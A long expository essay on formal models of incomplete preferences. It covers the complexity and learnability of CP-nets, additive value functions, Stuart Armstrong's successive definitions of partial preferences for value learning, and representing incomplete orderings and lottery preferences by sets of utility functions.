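Another diner cares mostly about matching the wine to the food. With red wine they prefer meat, and with white wine they prefer fish. With meat they prefer red, and with fish they prefer white. Each variable is now a parent of the other, so the net has a cycle. This example is from *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008).

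The preferences are still consistent. The diner prefers either matched meal to either mismatched one, but does not rank the two matched meals against each other, or the two mismatched ones. No acyclic net produces this ordering, because an acyclic net has at least one variable with no parents, and this diner has no unconditional preference about the dish or the wine.

Other cyclic nets are contradictory. One example keeps the same wine preferences, but the diner prefers fish when the wine is red and meat when it is white. Starting from meat with red, we can improve to fish with red, then fish with white, then meat with white, and then back to meat with red, so meat with red would have to be better than itself.

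Every acyclic net has at least one ranking that fits it. We can build one by sorting the outcomes by a variable with no parents, then sorting within each group by the next variable, using the table line that applies there, and so on. Boutilier and colleagues restrict most of their results to acyclic nets, partly for this reason and partly because they struggled to think of natural cyclic examples. They argue that a cycle makes all its variables equally important, which is unusual.

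However, the restriction excludes many rankings. Of the 24 ways to rank four meals without ties, the 8 that put either the two matched meals or the two mismatched meals in the top two places do not fit any acyclic net. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a result that, as the number of yes-or-no variables grows, the rankings that fit an acyclic net become an exponentially small share of the total.

Indifference causes a related problem. Suppose someone says, "I don't mind whether it's meat or fish, as long as the wine suits it." This becomes contradictory when represented as a net with dish as the parent of wine. Meat with red is as good as fish with red, which is worse than fish with white. But fish with white is as good as meat with white, which is worse than meat with red. The person's statement is reasonable, but the net represents it as indifference between the dishes when the wine stays the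 same, which isn't what they meant. Using suitability as a variable also solves this problem. Another solution is to merge dish and wine into one variable with four values, but merging many variables brings back the long lists that CP-nets were designed to avoid.

### The best outcome is easy to find, but comparisons are hard

In an acyclic net, the best outcome can be found in one pass through the variables, taking parents before children and assigning each variable its best value given the values already chosen. The diner picks meat and then red. If the kitchen has only fish, the same procedure starts from fish and picks white. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of variables. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. When a doctor zooms in on one scan, the program keeps that choice and recalculates how best to show everything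 else.

The method works when the restriction fixes particular values, but not when it rules out combinations, as a budget does. The single pass may then lead to a meal the diner can't afford, and choosing among the affordable meals requires comparing outcomes with each other.

Comparing two given outcomes is difficult because the proof may need a detour. In the dinner with soup, a meat main with fish soup and red wine beats a fish main with fish soup and white wine. The two dinners have the same soup, but every proof has to change it. Red wine is an improvement only with vegetable soup, and vegetable soup is an improvement only with a fish main. Starting from the worse dinner, the steps are:

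1. Change the fish soup to vegetable soup, which goes better with the fish main.
2. Change the white wine to red, which goes better with vegetable soup.
3. Change the fish main to meat.
4. Change the vegetable soup back to fish soup, which goes better with meat.

Changing the main course first would make the proof impossible to finish, because vegetable soup would no longer be an improvement and the wine could never become red. A program therefore has to search through possible orders of changes. Boutilier and colleagues construct a family of nets in which each variable depends only on the one before it, and the shortest proof for n variables has ((n + 1)/2)² steps when n is odd. This formula gives the four steps above for three variables and 2,601 steps for 101 variables.

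The difficulty depends on the shape of the net. For an NP-complete problem, we can check a proposed solution quickly but know of no method that always finds one quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

| Net with n yes-or-no variables | Deciding whether one outcome beats another |
|---|---|
| Tree: no cycles, at most one parent each | Time proportional to n² |
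| Polytree: no loops even if we ignore the arrows' directions, and a fixed limit on parents | Polynomial time |
| Acyclic, at most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic net | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Goldsmith and colleagues proved the PSPACE result and also showed that checking whether a net is consistent is equally hard. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) lowers from six to three the number of parents per variable at which the problem becomes NP-hard. It also lists as an open question whether the problem is in NP for acyclic nets in general. These are worst-case results, and pruning the search often helps in practice.

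It is easier to check whether we can put x above y without contradicting the tables. For any two outcomes in an acyclic net, a fast procedure finds at least one allowed order. A program can use it to sort a list of products without contradicting anything the customer has said. But the procedure fills gaps in the customer's preferences, so a customer who sees one camera listed above another can't tell whether that order follows from their answers or only from the sorting method.

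### Learning a net by asking questions

People rarely write out preference tables, so a program would have to infer them from people's answers to questions. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, study programs that ask a person to compare two outcomes differing in one attribute. Each question is an other-things-equal comparison, and the program must learn both the arrows and the tables.

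The VC dimension of these nets is the largest number of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers fits some net. For yes-or-no variables with no limit on parents, it is 2ⁿ − 1. With at most k parents per variable, it is at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1. An earlier theorem shows that any method that always identifies the net needs, in the worst case, at least log₂(4/3) (about 0.415) times as many questions as the VC dimension. For ten variables with no limit on parents, that is at least 425 questions. With at most one parent per variable, the bound falls to 8, although actual methods need more. Learning is therefore practical mainly for people whose preferences depend on few other things.

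Alanazi and colleagues cite earlier work by Dimopoulos and colleagues showing that these nets can be learned efficiently from comparisons between outcomes that differ in a single attribute, if the number of parents has a fixed limit. With unrestricted comparisons, even checking whether a given net fits the answers is NP-hard for nets with up to two parents per variable. This is still true when the outcomes differ in at most two attributes. But with ten yes-or-no attributes, only about 1% of pairs differ in exactly one. Ordinary purchases will seldom provide such pairs, so a program has to ask for them.

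People also make mistakes, so Alanazi and colleagues adapt their method for trees to handle some wrong or missing answers, under assumptions about how many there are. Their guarantees still require the person's underlying preferences to fit an acyclic net, which excludes the diner who cares only about the match.

### When separate preferences add up

A CP-net contains no exchange rates, so on the grid of health and wealth it ranks no more pairs than dominance does. An extension, the TCP-net, adds statements that one variable matters more than another. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a traveller on a night flight cares more about the seat than the airline. That statement ranks a good seat on the worse airline above a bad seat on the better one, but it doesn't specify how much of one good is worth how much of another.

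An additive value function does. It is a utility function that scores each variable separately and adds the scores:

v(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

For a sum of scores to match someone's preferences, each variable must be preferentially independent of the rest, but that isn't enough. Suppose jobs differ in pay, length of commute and whether the train has desks. Higher pay, a shorter commute and desks are each better whatever the other two are. The person would accept a long commute for higher pay if both trains have desks, but not if neither does. No sum can represent this, because the two jobs in each comparison get the same score for desks, so desks can't affect which job has the higher total.

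Mutual preferential independence excludes such cases. It requires every group of variables, not just each single variable, to be preferentially independent of the rest. In the job example, pay and commute as a group are not preferentially independent of the other variables.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that this condition is sufficient when at least three variables affect the person's preferences, the variables vary continuously, and the ordering is complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity of the ordering means that a small enough change to an outcome can't reverse a strict preference. This excludes the health-first rule, under which no amount of wealth makes up for even the smallest loss of health.

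With two variables, mutual independence only means that each is independent of the other, so representing preferences as a sum requires a further condition. Suppose (1,0) is as good as (0,1), so the first step in health is worth the first step in wealth. Suppose also that (2,1) is as good as (1,2), so the second steps are worth the same. In a sum, the two steps in health must then together be worth the two steps in wealth, which makes (2,0) as good as (0,2). "More is better" doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be an extra assumption.

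These theorems assume a complete ordering, meaning that the person can already rank every pair. They give the conditions under which those preferences can be represented as a sum. Any missing rankings still have to come from questions about trade-offs.

One method uses a step in one good, such as the step from health 0 to health 1, as the unit of measurement. If, starting with no health and no wealth, increasing wealth to w₁ would be just as good as that step, then w₁ is worth one unit. If, starting from health 0 and wealth w₁, increasing wealth to w₂ would be just as good as the same step, then w₂ is worth two units. Repeating this produces a scale for wealth, and the same unit can then measure every other good.

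With ten goods at four levels each, a sum has 30 step sizes. Using one as the unit leaves 29 numbers, which are enough to rank all of the roughly 550 billion pairs of outcomes. If each good's steps are equal in value, nine numbers are enough. Boutilier and colleagues point out that engineers often make assumptions of this kind and ask users only for weights. So few numbers are enough because the sum assumes that trade-offs never depend on the background. If that is false, as in the job example, even perfectly accurate weights will rank some outcomes wrongly.

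The choice of variables matters here too. If a diner wants red wine with meat and white with fish, a score for the dish plus a score for the wine can't represent these preferences, because the sum ranks the wines the same way for both dishes. A score for the dish plus a score for whether the wine suits it does represent them. If meat is worth 2 points and a suitable wine is worth 1, the meals score 3, 2, 1 and 0, in the order of the CP-net's chain. If meat is worth 1 point and a suitable wine is worth 2, fish with white moves above meat with white. The original net rules out this second ranking because it assumes the diner prefers meat to fish whatever the wine.

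## Three definitions of a partial preference

In Stuart Armstrong's work on value learning, a partial preference belongs to the small mental model that a person is using when they make a judgement. Someone deciding whether to run for a bus, for example, thinks only about the bus, their knees and perhaps the rain. A CP-net doesn't match this way of thinking, because its builder has to list all the variables before stating any preference. A reader's response, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, describes partial preferences as simple statements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model behind it.

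Armstrong defined partial preferences three times between March and September 2019. He wanted a definition close to how people think, so that each thought corresponds to one partial preference. He also wanted it to be simple to turn into a utility function.

### Foreground and background

The March definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, splits the description of an outcome in two. Y is a set of foreground values, which the person is thinking about, and Z is a set of background values, which cover everything else. Any y in Y combines with any z in Z to make an outcome, (y, z). A partial preference picks two foreground values, y+ and y−, and makes this judgement:

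(y+, z) is better than (y−, z), for every z in Z.

Armstrong's example is whether to walk or run home. The foreground might contain how tired he is, how running would make him feel and how people might look at him. It might contain just one thing, such as the monster with teeth behind him, or whether he will be home in time to meet a friend. The background includes the GDP of Sweden, the distance from Earth to the Voyager 2 probe and the number of deaths from malaria.

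Both outcomes in each comparison share the same z, so this is the "equal" reading of "other things being equal". But Armstrong adds a condition from the "normal" reading, that the background variables are irrelevant only while they stay in a reasonable range. If Swedish GDP hit zero, or Voyager 2 were about to crash into his head, he might well change his pace. Z therefore contains only ordinary backgrounds, and the preference doesn't rank outcomes with other backgrounds.

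Using both conditions solves a problem that the "equal" reading has on its own. The man who doesn't care about the colour of poisoned wine now counts as preferring red to white, because Z leaves out the backgrounds with poison. He still compares only glasses that are alike in other respects.

Someone then has to know where the normal range ends. Armstrong accepts that people's idea of Z is implicit, incomplete and often wrong, but argues that this doesn't matter. The number of people malaria kills is irrelevant to his walk home, whether he believes it's thousands or millions. This argument works well for mistakes inside the range, but not for mistakes about where it ends. A program that observes him only on ordinary days gets no evidence about which unusual events would change his mind, and he couldn't list them all if asked.

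A commenter asked how this differed from a causal net in which the foreground variables are the direct causes of the decision. Armstrong replied that background variables can also affect the decision if they take extreme values and the person knows about them. For example, his choice between walking and running could reverse if someone were filming him and various moral and immoral groups had bet billions on what he would do. He agreed that the two descriptions look very similar when the background variables stay within their standard range.

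He also suspected that he was reinventing an existing idea, and asked readers what to search for. One reader suggested the literature on ceteris paribus laws, which are generalisations that hold only while other conditions stay the same, and said that modal logic with possible worlds might also be relevant.

### Where two values fall short

The definition can't capture the simple judgement that "the more people smile, the better the world is". If y+ is three people smiling and y− is two, the partial preference ranks three smiles above two. It can't also rank two above one, because it has only two foreground values. On the grid of health and wealth, a preference for health 3 over health 2 ranks four pairs of outcomes, one for each level of wealth, while "more health is better" ranks 24.

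One could avoid this problem with a bundle of partial preferences: three smiles over two, two over one, and one over none, with transitivity supplying the remaining comparisons. But in a world of eight billion people, the bundle would need eight billion partial preferences to represent one thought. Armstrong's comments under *Toy model piece #1* show why he would resist this. He means each partial preference to represent a single mental model, such as "increased income is better", and he gives it its own weight when combining it with others.

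DavidHolmes, a mathematician, found a different fault. Armstrong wanted the rule that combines y and z to be a local homeomorphism. Roughly, this means that small changes in y and z can move the outcome in every direction, and that different small changes lead to different outcomes. The counterexample uses Möbius bands, which are strips given a half twist and joined at the ends.

Suppose the possible outcomes form two Möbius bands, and every outcome on the first band is better than every outcome on the second. Let z be a position along the centre line of a band, and let the foreground value determine which band we are on. Then for every z, the outcome on the first band is better than its partner on the second. The definition excludes this case, even though it looks like a clear example of a partial preference.

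This is because changing z only moves us along the centre line, so changing y has to move us away from it, towards the edges. A thin strip around the centre line would then have one edge where y is higher and one where it is lower, like an ordinary paper ring. A Möbius band has no such strip, because someone who walks once around the centre line with their left hand pointing at what looks like one edge comes back with it pointing the opposite way.

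DavidHolmes also proved that this can't happen if the set of backgrounds can shrink continuously to a point, as a line or a solid ball can. He accepted that his example was artificial, but wanted approaches to AI safety to be robust against flaws in our understanding of physics. His example shows that requiring a smooth foreground variable was an extra assumption. Outcomes with the same background can still be compared without it.

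Armstrong replied in August that he had already replaced the definition because of other problems.

### Any preorder at all

The replacement, in *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited*, dates from July. It allows any preorder on the set of outcomes to count as a partial preference. Let w(n, v) be an outcome with n people smiling, where v gives the values of all the other relevant variables. The judgement about smiles becomes:

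w(m, v′) ≿ w(n, v) if and only if v′ = v and m ≥ n.

This ranks three smiles above two and two above one, and still compares only outcomes with the same background. Every partial preference of the March kind also fits the definition if we keep its strict comparisons and add that each outcome is at least as good as itself.

The definition is too broad, because almost anything else fits it too. The dominance ordering on the grid combines a judgement about health with a judgement about wealth, but it would count as a single partial preference. So would a complete ranking of every possible outcome, which nobody could hold in their head. There are 355 preorders on four outcomes and 209,527 on six.

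Preorders also turn circular judgements into ties. Armstrong imagines someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. Because the coast forms a loop, transitivity makes each city at least as nice as every other, so the preorder ranks them all as equal. When a commenter asked how a strict cycle would work, Armstrong answered that a preorder can't contain one. This keeps the theory consistent, but it misrepresents the person's view that each city is nicer than the last.

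Armstrong expected most partial preferences to fit what he called the sensible case, in which outcomes fall into separate chains. Any two outcomes in the same chain are ranked, and outcomes in different chains can't be compared. The judgement about smiles is an example, with one chain for each background.

One commenter objected to the name because someone who ranks w₃ above both w₁ and w₂, without comparing w₁ and w₂, doesn't have a set of separate chains. Armstrong agreed that preorders needn't split into chains and claimed only that sensible partial preferences should. The commenter was not satisfied, because this requirement lets a person whose outcomes all have the form (n, v) express a preference about n but never about anything inside v. Another reader defended Armstrong, saying he was describing one preference at a time and planned to build a lot more on top.

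That defence works for judgements about different features, since a person can hold one partial preference about smiles and another about income. It works less well for the commenter's own example, because ranking one thing above two others is a very ordinary kind of preference.

By August, Armstrong had doubts too. He told DavidHolmes that preorders could express everything he wanted but were a much less intuitive account of how humans model things. He thought he might later find a definition less general than a preorder but more general than the March one.

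### Taking one away

He published it in September, in *Toy model piece #4*. It replaces the two foreground values with a map that makes an outcome slightly worse. Let W be the finite set of all outcomes, which Armstrong takes to be universes with their whole history. Let D be some subset of W, and let l be a one-to-one map from D into W, so that l never sends two different outcomes to the same place. The partial preference is:

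x is better than l(x), for every x in D.

For the judgement about smiles, l(x) is the same as x but with one smile fewer. Applying l again removes another smile, so the map that puts three smiles above two also puts two above one.

The March definition is now a special case. Armstrong illustrates it with someone who prefers a chocolate ice-cream to a kick in the groin. D contains the outcomes with the ice-cream, and l swaps the ice-cream for the kick while keeping the background the same. No outcome with the kick is in D, so l can't be applied twice and each chain has only two members.

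Whatever map we choose, it sorts the outcomes into chains and loops. To see why, draw an arrow from each x in D to l(x):

1. At most one arrow leaves each outcome, because l sends it to one place.
2. At most one arrow arrives at each outcome, because l is one-to-one.
3. Start anywhere and follow the arrows. W is finite, so we either stop at an outcome outside D or return to one we have already visited.
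4. If we return, it must be to the starting point. Every later outcome on the route already has an arrow arriving from the one before it, and can't have a second.

Following the arrows backwards gives the upper part of a chain, up to an outcome that no arrow points to. On the grid, the map that lowers health by one level produces four chains of four outcomes, one for each level of wealth. Together with transitivity, the twelve arrows rank the same 24 pairs as "more health is better" does.

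This excludes most of the structures that made preorders unwieldy. If we treat the members of a loop as tied, 99 of the 355 preorders on four outcomes consist of separate chains and loops. On six outcomes, 5,693 of the 209,527 preorders do, which is less than 3%. Armstrong can now get a utility function by counting steps along each chain, so he no longer needs the complicated procedure he used for general preorders.

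Loops are still a problem for this definition. If l takes each Australian city to the next one anticlockwise, every city is better than itself. Armstrong gives all the outcomes in a loop the same utility, so the strict "better than" in his definition really applies only to chains.

The map l also needs the right step size. Suppose someone thinks that more money is better, and l subtracts $100. It takes $200 to $100 and then to $0, and it takes $150 to $50. These two chains never meet, so l doesn't rank $200 above $150. To express the full judgement, l has to take each amount to the next smaller amount found in any outcome.

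The formal definition doesn't require l(x) to resemble x, so a one-to-one map from each outcome to an unrelated one would qualify. Armstrong instead relies on interpreting l as changing the key feature that makes one outcome better than the other. So whoever chooses the map decides what "other things being equal" holds fixed. Sven Ove Hansson's function for selecting pairs of alternatives leaves the same decision open. The choice of D can replace the normal range, since we can leave out the outcomes in which Swedish GDP is zero.

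### A village, a planet and the stars

Armstrong's main example for the new definition is the judgement that n + 1 people is better than n people. The map removes one person, so each chain runs from the largest possible population down to zero. Whether the judgement is correct is a question for population ethics, and here it matters only whether the definition can express it.

If the number of people is the foreground y and everything else is the background z, then the possible values of y depend on z. Armstrong considers three backgrounds. An idyllic village might hold thousands of people, and an Earthbound human population might reach trillions. A civilisation spread across many stars, in which many people are uploads (minds that run on computers), could have a far larger population still.

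A single split into Y and Z has to combine every population size with every background. If Y includes 10²⁰ people to cover the star-spanning civilisation, the split also produces an idyllic village of 10²⁰ people, which Armstrong rightly calls nonsense. Capping Y at a number that suits the village loses nearly all the comparisons for the star-spanning civilisation. The table shows the size of the problem, with illustrative upper limits of 5,000, one trillion and 10²⁰.

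| Background | Largest possible population | Share of population sizes kept if Y stops at 5,000 | Impossible outcomes added if Y runs to 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idyllic village | 5,000 | all | about 10²⁰ |
| Earthbound population | 10¹² | about 1 in 200 million | about 10²⁰ |
| Star-spanning civilisation | 10²⁰ | about 1 in 20 million billion | none |

The map l avoids the choice. It takes a village of 5,000 to a village of 4,999, and a civilisation of 10²⁰ to one with one person fewer. The chain for the village is far shorter than the chain for the civilisation. Near any outcome, we can still describe l as changing one foreground variable against a fixed background, but we can't use the same range of foreground values everywhere.

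Doyle and Wellman dealt with missing combinations of height and weight by adding fictitious outcomes, and a person might manage to imagine someone short and trim. It's much harder to see what a judgement about a village of 10²⁰ people would be about, and the September definition has the advantage of not requiring such judgements.

### Apples over bananas and peaches

The main objection in the comments was that a map can't express an everyday preference like "I prefer apples to both bananas and peaches". It would have to send the apple outcome to both the banana outcome and the peach outcome, but a map sends each outcome to only one place. A chain from apple to banana to peach would also rank bananas above peaches, which the person never did. Preorders dealt with this case easily.

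Armstrong answered by splitting the statement into two partial preferences, one for each of the other fruits. The commenter then wondered whether the example had been a composite of two preferences. Armstrong had drawn a similar distinction a few days earlier in *Simple and composite partial preferences*, where he contrasts judgements like "this painting is better than that one" with questions that people have to reason through.

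Splitting the statement into two maps gives the right ranking, with apples above bananas and above peaches, and bananas and peaches unranked. But allowing the split weakens Armstrong's case against his own March definition. He gave that definition up because it couldn't express "the more people smile, the better" as a single preference, although a bundle of preferences could have expressed it. "Apples are my favourite fruit" also sounds like a single thought, and with twenty kinds of fruit it takes nineteen maps. Perhaps people do think of favourites as a series of separate comparisons. Armstrong had written in July that the best way to model partial models was an empirical question, and he gives no evidence from psychology for any of his three definitions.

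The one-to-one condition causes a similar difficulty in his own population example. If outcomes are whole histories, they specify which people exist as well as how many. Suppose the only possible people are Ann, Bob and Cat, and nothing else varies. Removing one person from "Ann alone", "Bob alone" or "Cat alone" gives the same empty world, but a one-to-one map can send only one of these three outcomes there.

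There are 19 pairs in which one outcome has everyone in the other and at least one person more. A single map can rank at most eight of them. For example, it can go from all three people to Ann and Bob, then to Ann, then to nobody, and on separate chains take Bob and Cat to Bob, and Ann and Cat to Cat. The eleven missing pairs include "Bob alone" against the empty world. If outcomes give only the number of people, the problem disappears, as it does in the village, but then the description leaves out who those people are.

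Another commenter asked why Armstrong didn't define a partial preference as a preorder made up of separate chains and cycles. Armstrong replied that the two approaches were equivalent, and that the map felt more intuitive and closer to what humans seem to have in their minds. They are equivalent for chains, since we can recover the map by sending each outcome to the next one down. But for loops, the preorder loses the direction. "Cities get nicer clockwise" and "cities get nicer anticlockwise" have different maps but the same preorder, in which all the cities are tied.

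### The likeness to CP-nets

A commenter on Armstrong's July post had mentioned CP-nets. In a footnote to the September post, Armstrong wrote that his population example resembles a CP-net if we read it as a preference over population size with the other variables held constant.

The connection is closer than the footnote suggests. In a CP-net without ties, we can turn a variable's whole table into one map that takes each value to the next best and leaves the other variables unchanged. For the diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish, the map takes meat with red to meat with white, and fish with white to fish with red. The March definition couldn't express this as a single preference, because its y+ had to be the same wine for every dish.

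So a CP-net with n variables amounts to n of Armstrong's maps. The diner's second map, for the dish, takes each meat meal to the fish meal with the same wine. Together, the two maps produce the net's chain of four meals.

The reverse doesn't always work. Boutilier and colleagues allow some combinations of values to be infeasible in a given situation, but the net still ranks them. A net with separate variables for population and type of society would therefore have to rank villages of 10²⁰ people. CP-nets also have a different purpose, as the commenter pointed out. A CP-net doesn't turn into a utility function, and Armstrong needed something that does.

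## Representing an incomplete ordering by a set of utility functions

No single utility function can reproduce an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked, such as the one that "more is better" gives on the grid of health and wealth, because any two numbers can be compared. We can either rank the remaining pairs and then look for one function, or leave them unranked and use several functions.

### Filling the gaps

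Filling them is always possible. In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order has a completion. For finitely many outcomes the proof is short:

1. Pick two unranked outcomes, x and y, and put x above y.
2. Add what transitivity now requires: everything at least as good as x goes above everything that y is at least as good as.
3. This can't create a cycle. A cycle would require y to have been above x already, and the two were unranked.
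4. Repeat until no unranked pair is left.

Infinite sets need transfinite induction, which carries the same procedure on past infinitely many steps.

Step 1 could just as well have put y above x, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one completion to another. If we count only completions without ties, a grid with two levels of each good has 2, a grid with three levels has 42, and the four-level grid has 24,024. (The hook length formula from combinatorics gives these numbers. For each outcome, count the outcomes with more of one good and the same amount of the other, and add one. Multiply these counts together and divide 16! by the product.)

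The 36 trade-offs on the four-level grid could be settled in 2³⁶ ways, or about 69 billion, but transitivity leaves only 24,024 completions. It doesn't help determine the exchange rate between health and wealth, though. Exactly half of the completions put (2,1) above (1,2), because swapping health and wealth turns each completion that does so into one that doesn't, and vice versa.

Counting completions is an unreliable way to compare two outcomes, because the result depends on the grid. Only 462 of the completions, or 1 in 52, put (3,0) above (2,3), which seems to confirm the common view that three levels of wealth are worth one level of health. But if we leave out wealth levels 1 and 2 and keep everything else, 5 of the 14 remaining completions put (3,0) above (2,3). The share rises from 2% to 36%, although the two outcomes and everyone's opinions of them are the same.

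### Requiring every function to agree

The alternative is to keep a set U of utility functions and accept only unanimous rankings:

x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Outcome x is strictly better than y if every function gives x at least as high a number as y and at least one gives x a higher number. If one function puts x higher and another puts y higher, the two outcomes are incomparable. Two functions are enough to represent "more is better" on the grid, one equal to health and the other to wealth.

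Every preorder ≿ can be represented by a set of utility functions, meaning that x ≿ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value as y. For each outcome z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x ≿ z, and 0 otherwise. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x ≿ z whenever y ≿ z, so no function gives y a higher value than x. If x is not at least as good as y, then u_y(y) = 1 and u_y(x) = 0.

The construction works for any preorder, sensible or not, so the existence of such a set of utility functions is not evidence that a person has several in mind. The representation becomes informative when we restrict the form of the functions.

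### A range of weights

Suppose someone values outcomes by a weighted average,

u = a × health + (1 − a) × wealth,

but will only commit to a weight a between 0.3 and 0.6. In other words, a step in health is worth somewhere between 0.43 and 1.5 steps in wealth.

"More is better" is not enough to rank (1,3) against (2,1), because choosing between them involves a trade-off. The first scores 3 − 2a and the second scores 1 + a, so the first leads by 2 − 3a. This lead falls from 1.1 when a is 0.3 to 0.2 when a is 0.6, so (1,3) is better for every weight in the range.

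The utility of (3,1) minus that of (1,3) is 4a − 2, which is negative when a is below 0.5 and positive when a is above it. The range contains weights on both sides of 0.5, so the two outcomes are incomparable.

Changing the range changes how much of the grid has a ranking:

| Weight on health | Pairs ranked, out of 120 | (1,3) against (2,1) | (3,1) against (1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 84 | unranked | unranked |
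| 0.2 to 0.8 | 84 | unranked | unranked |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 98 | (1,3) better | unranked |
| 0.41 to 0.49 | 120 | (1,3) better | (1,3) better |
| exactly 0.5 | 120, with 14 ties | (1,3) better | tied |

The full range of weights from 0 to 1 gives only the dominance ordering, and a single weight gives a complete ordering. The rows between are less predictable. Ruling out weights below 0.2 and above 0.8 ranks no additional pairs on this grid, because even the most lopsided trade-off (three steps against one) reverses at 0.25 or 0.75, and both weights are still allowed. Yet a person can rank all 120 pairs without fixing an exact exchange rate.

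The score differences change linearly with a, so the functions at the two endpoints, a = 0.3 and a = 0.6, give the same ordering as the whole interval. This ordering is again dominance, with the two utility functions in place of the two goods.

### Lotteries

The person whose weight a lies between 0.41 and 0.49 ranks every pair of sure outcomes, but can't rank (1,0) for certain against an 80% chance of (0,1) with (0,0) otherwise. The first option is worth a and the second 0.8 × (1 − a). These are equal at about a = 0.44, so some weights in the range favor the first option and others favor the second.

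Economists call such a gamble a lottery when its probabilities are known. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. One of these axioms is completeness, which says that a person can always compare two options. They doubted this, and suggested in passing that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop the idea.

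In 1962, Robert Aumann looked for a single function whose expected value is higher for p than for q whenever the person strictly prefers p, and equal whenever the person is indifferent between them. The average weight, a = 0.45, gives such a function for the person whose weights range from 0.3 to 0.6. But like any single function, it doesn't show which pairs the person leaves unranked.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, instead kept the gaps and proved a theorem for sets of utilities. Manolo (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, apparently an earlier draft of the same article, sets out the axioms. The preference relation must be a preorder, but it need not be complete. Two more conditions apply:

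- Independence: if p ≿ q, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves the ranking.
- Continuity: if pₙ ≿ qₙ all the way along two converging sequences of lotteries, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second.

When the set of prizes is compact (any finite set is), these conditions hold if and only if there is a set of continuous utility functions such that p ≿ q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility as q under every function in the set. The continuity condition is slightly stronger than the one some economists use. The weaker version is enough when the set of prizes is finite, but the draft leaves open whether it is enough for infinite compact sets.

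A geometric argument shows where the set comes from. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, uses it in a more general setting, and with finitely many prizes it goes as follows:

1. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities. By independence, whether p ≿ q depends only on the difference p − q.
2. Call a difference good if it leads to something at least as good. Any good difference stays good when we scale it up or down, and the sum of two good differences is good, so together they form a cone. Continuity adds the cone's edges.
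3. A single utility function divides all differences into those that raise expected utility and those that lower it, with a flat boundary between them.
4. Any closed convex cone is the overlap of the half-spaces that contain it. Each half-space corresponds to one utility function in the set.

If we add completeness, the cone widens until it fills a half-space, and one function is enough.

A single utility function that represents a complete ordering is unique only up to its scale and zero point. With a set of functions, we can also add or remove functions that are weighted sums of others in the set without changing the preferences it represents. For example, a set with only the weights 0.3 and 0.6 represents the same preferences as a set with every weight from 0.3 to 0.6. Even perfect information about someone's rankings therefore wouldn't show whether they have two conflicting considerations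 or a continuous range.

Weighted sums also yield an Aumann-style function. The draft's proof scales down a sequence of functions from the set and adds them up. If no function ranks p below q and at least one ranks p above q, the sum ranks p above q. The scaling is arbitrary but affects the resulting ranking. Adding the functions for a = 0.3 and a = 0.6 gives the same ranking as a = 0.45, which puts (3,0) above (0,2). If we first multiply the a = 0.3 function by three, the sum gives the same ranking as a = 0.375, which puts (0,2) above (3,0).

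### What other-things-equal judgements imply about lotteries

If we know only that more money is better, the set contains every increasing function of money. One lottery then beats another only if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. A coin flip between $10 and $20 beats a sure $10, but it is incomparable with a sure $15. If we also know that the person never likes risk for its own sake, only the concave functions in the set remain (those whose graphs never bend upwards), and a sure $15 is at least as good as the coin flip.

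Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, applies the same idea to outcomes with several features. For example, a laboratory buying cloud computing may judge that, other things being equal, more memory, more storage and a lower price are each better. If the hardware is fixed but the price is uncertain, a one-half chance of the low price is better than a one-third chance, with the high price otherwise. One lottery is better than another if moving probability from worse contracts to better ones turns the second into the first, and Sauro gives a fast procedure for checking whether such moves exist. The other-things-equal judgements therefore extend to risky options without an exchange rate between memory, storage and price.

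Sauro also shows that "drop completeness and keep the other axioms" is ambiguous. He takes six lists of axioms that describe the same preferences when each list includes completeness. When he replaces completeness with reflexivity, only two of the six remain equivalent. One of the lists requires that whenever f lies strictly between g and h, some mixture of g and h is exactly as good as f. Complete preferences that satisfy Dubra and colleagues' conditions also meet this requirement, but many incomplete ones do not.

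### When beliefs are uncertain too

So far the probabilities have been known, but often they aren't, and a person may be as unsure about how likely rain is as about what a concert is worth. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) allows for both kinds of uncertainty. The options are acts that lead to different lotteries depending on the state of the world. The paper represents a person's preferences by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution over states and a utility function over prizes.

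| | Dubra and colleagues | Seidenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basic relation | At least as good as | Strictly better than |
| Completeness | Dropped | Dropped |
| Transitivity | Kept | Kept |
| Independence | Kept | Kept |
| Continuity | Kept, in a fairly strong form | Replaced with a condition on limits |
| Result | A set of utility functions | A set of utilities over acts; with two more axioms, probability–utility pairs |

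The two extra axioms concern whether a prize has the same value in every state, and they secure this only approximately.

Seidenfeld and colleagues had to change the usual continuity axiom because it is too strict for incomplete preferences. For example, someone may know only that the middle of three prizes is better than the worst and worse than the best. If the worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the middle prize's utility could be anything in between. The usual axiom requires this person to prefer a gamble on the best prize to the middle prize when the risk of getting the worst is small enough. But they don't prefer any such gamble, because the middle prize might be worth almost as much as the best.

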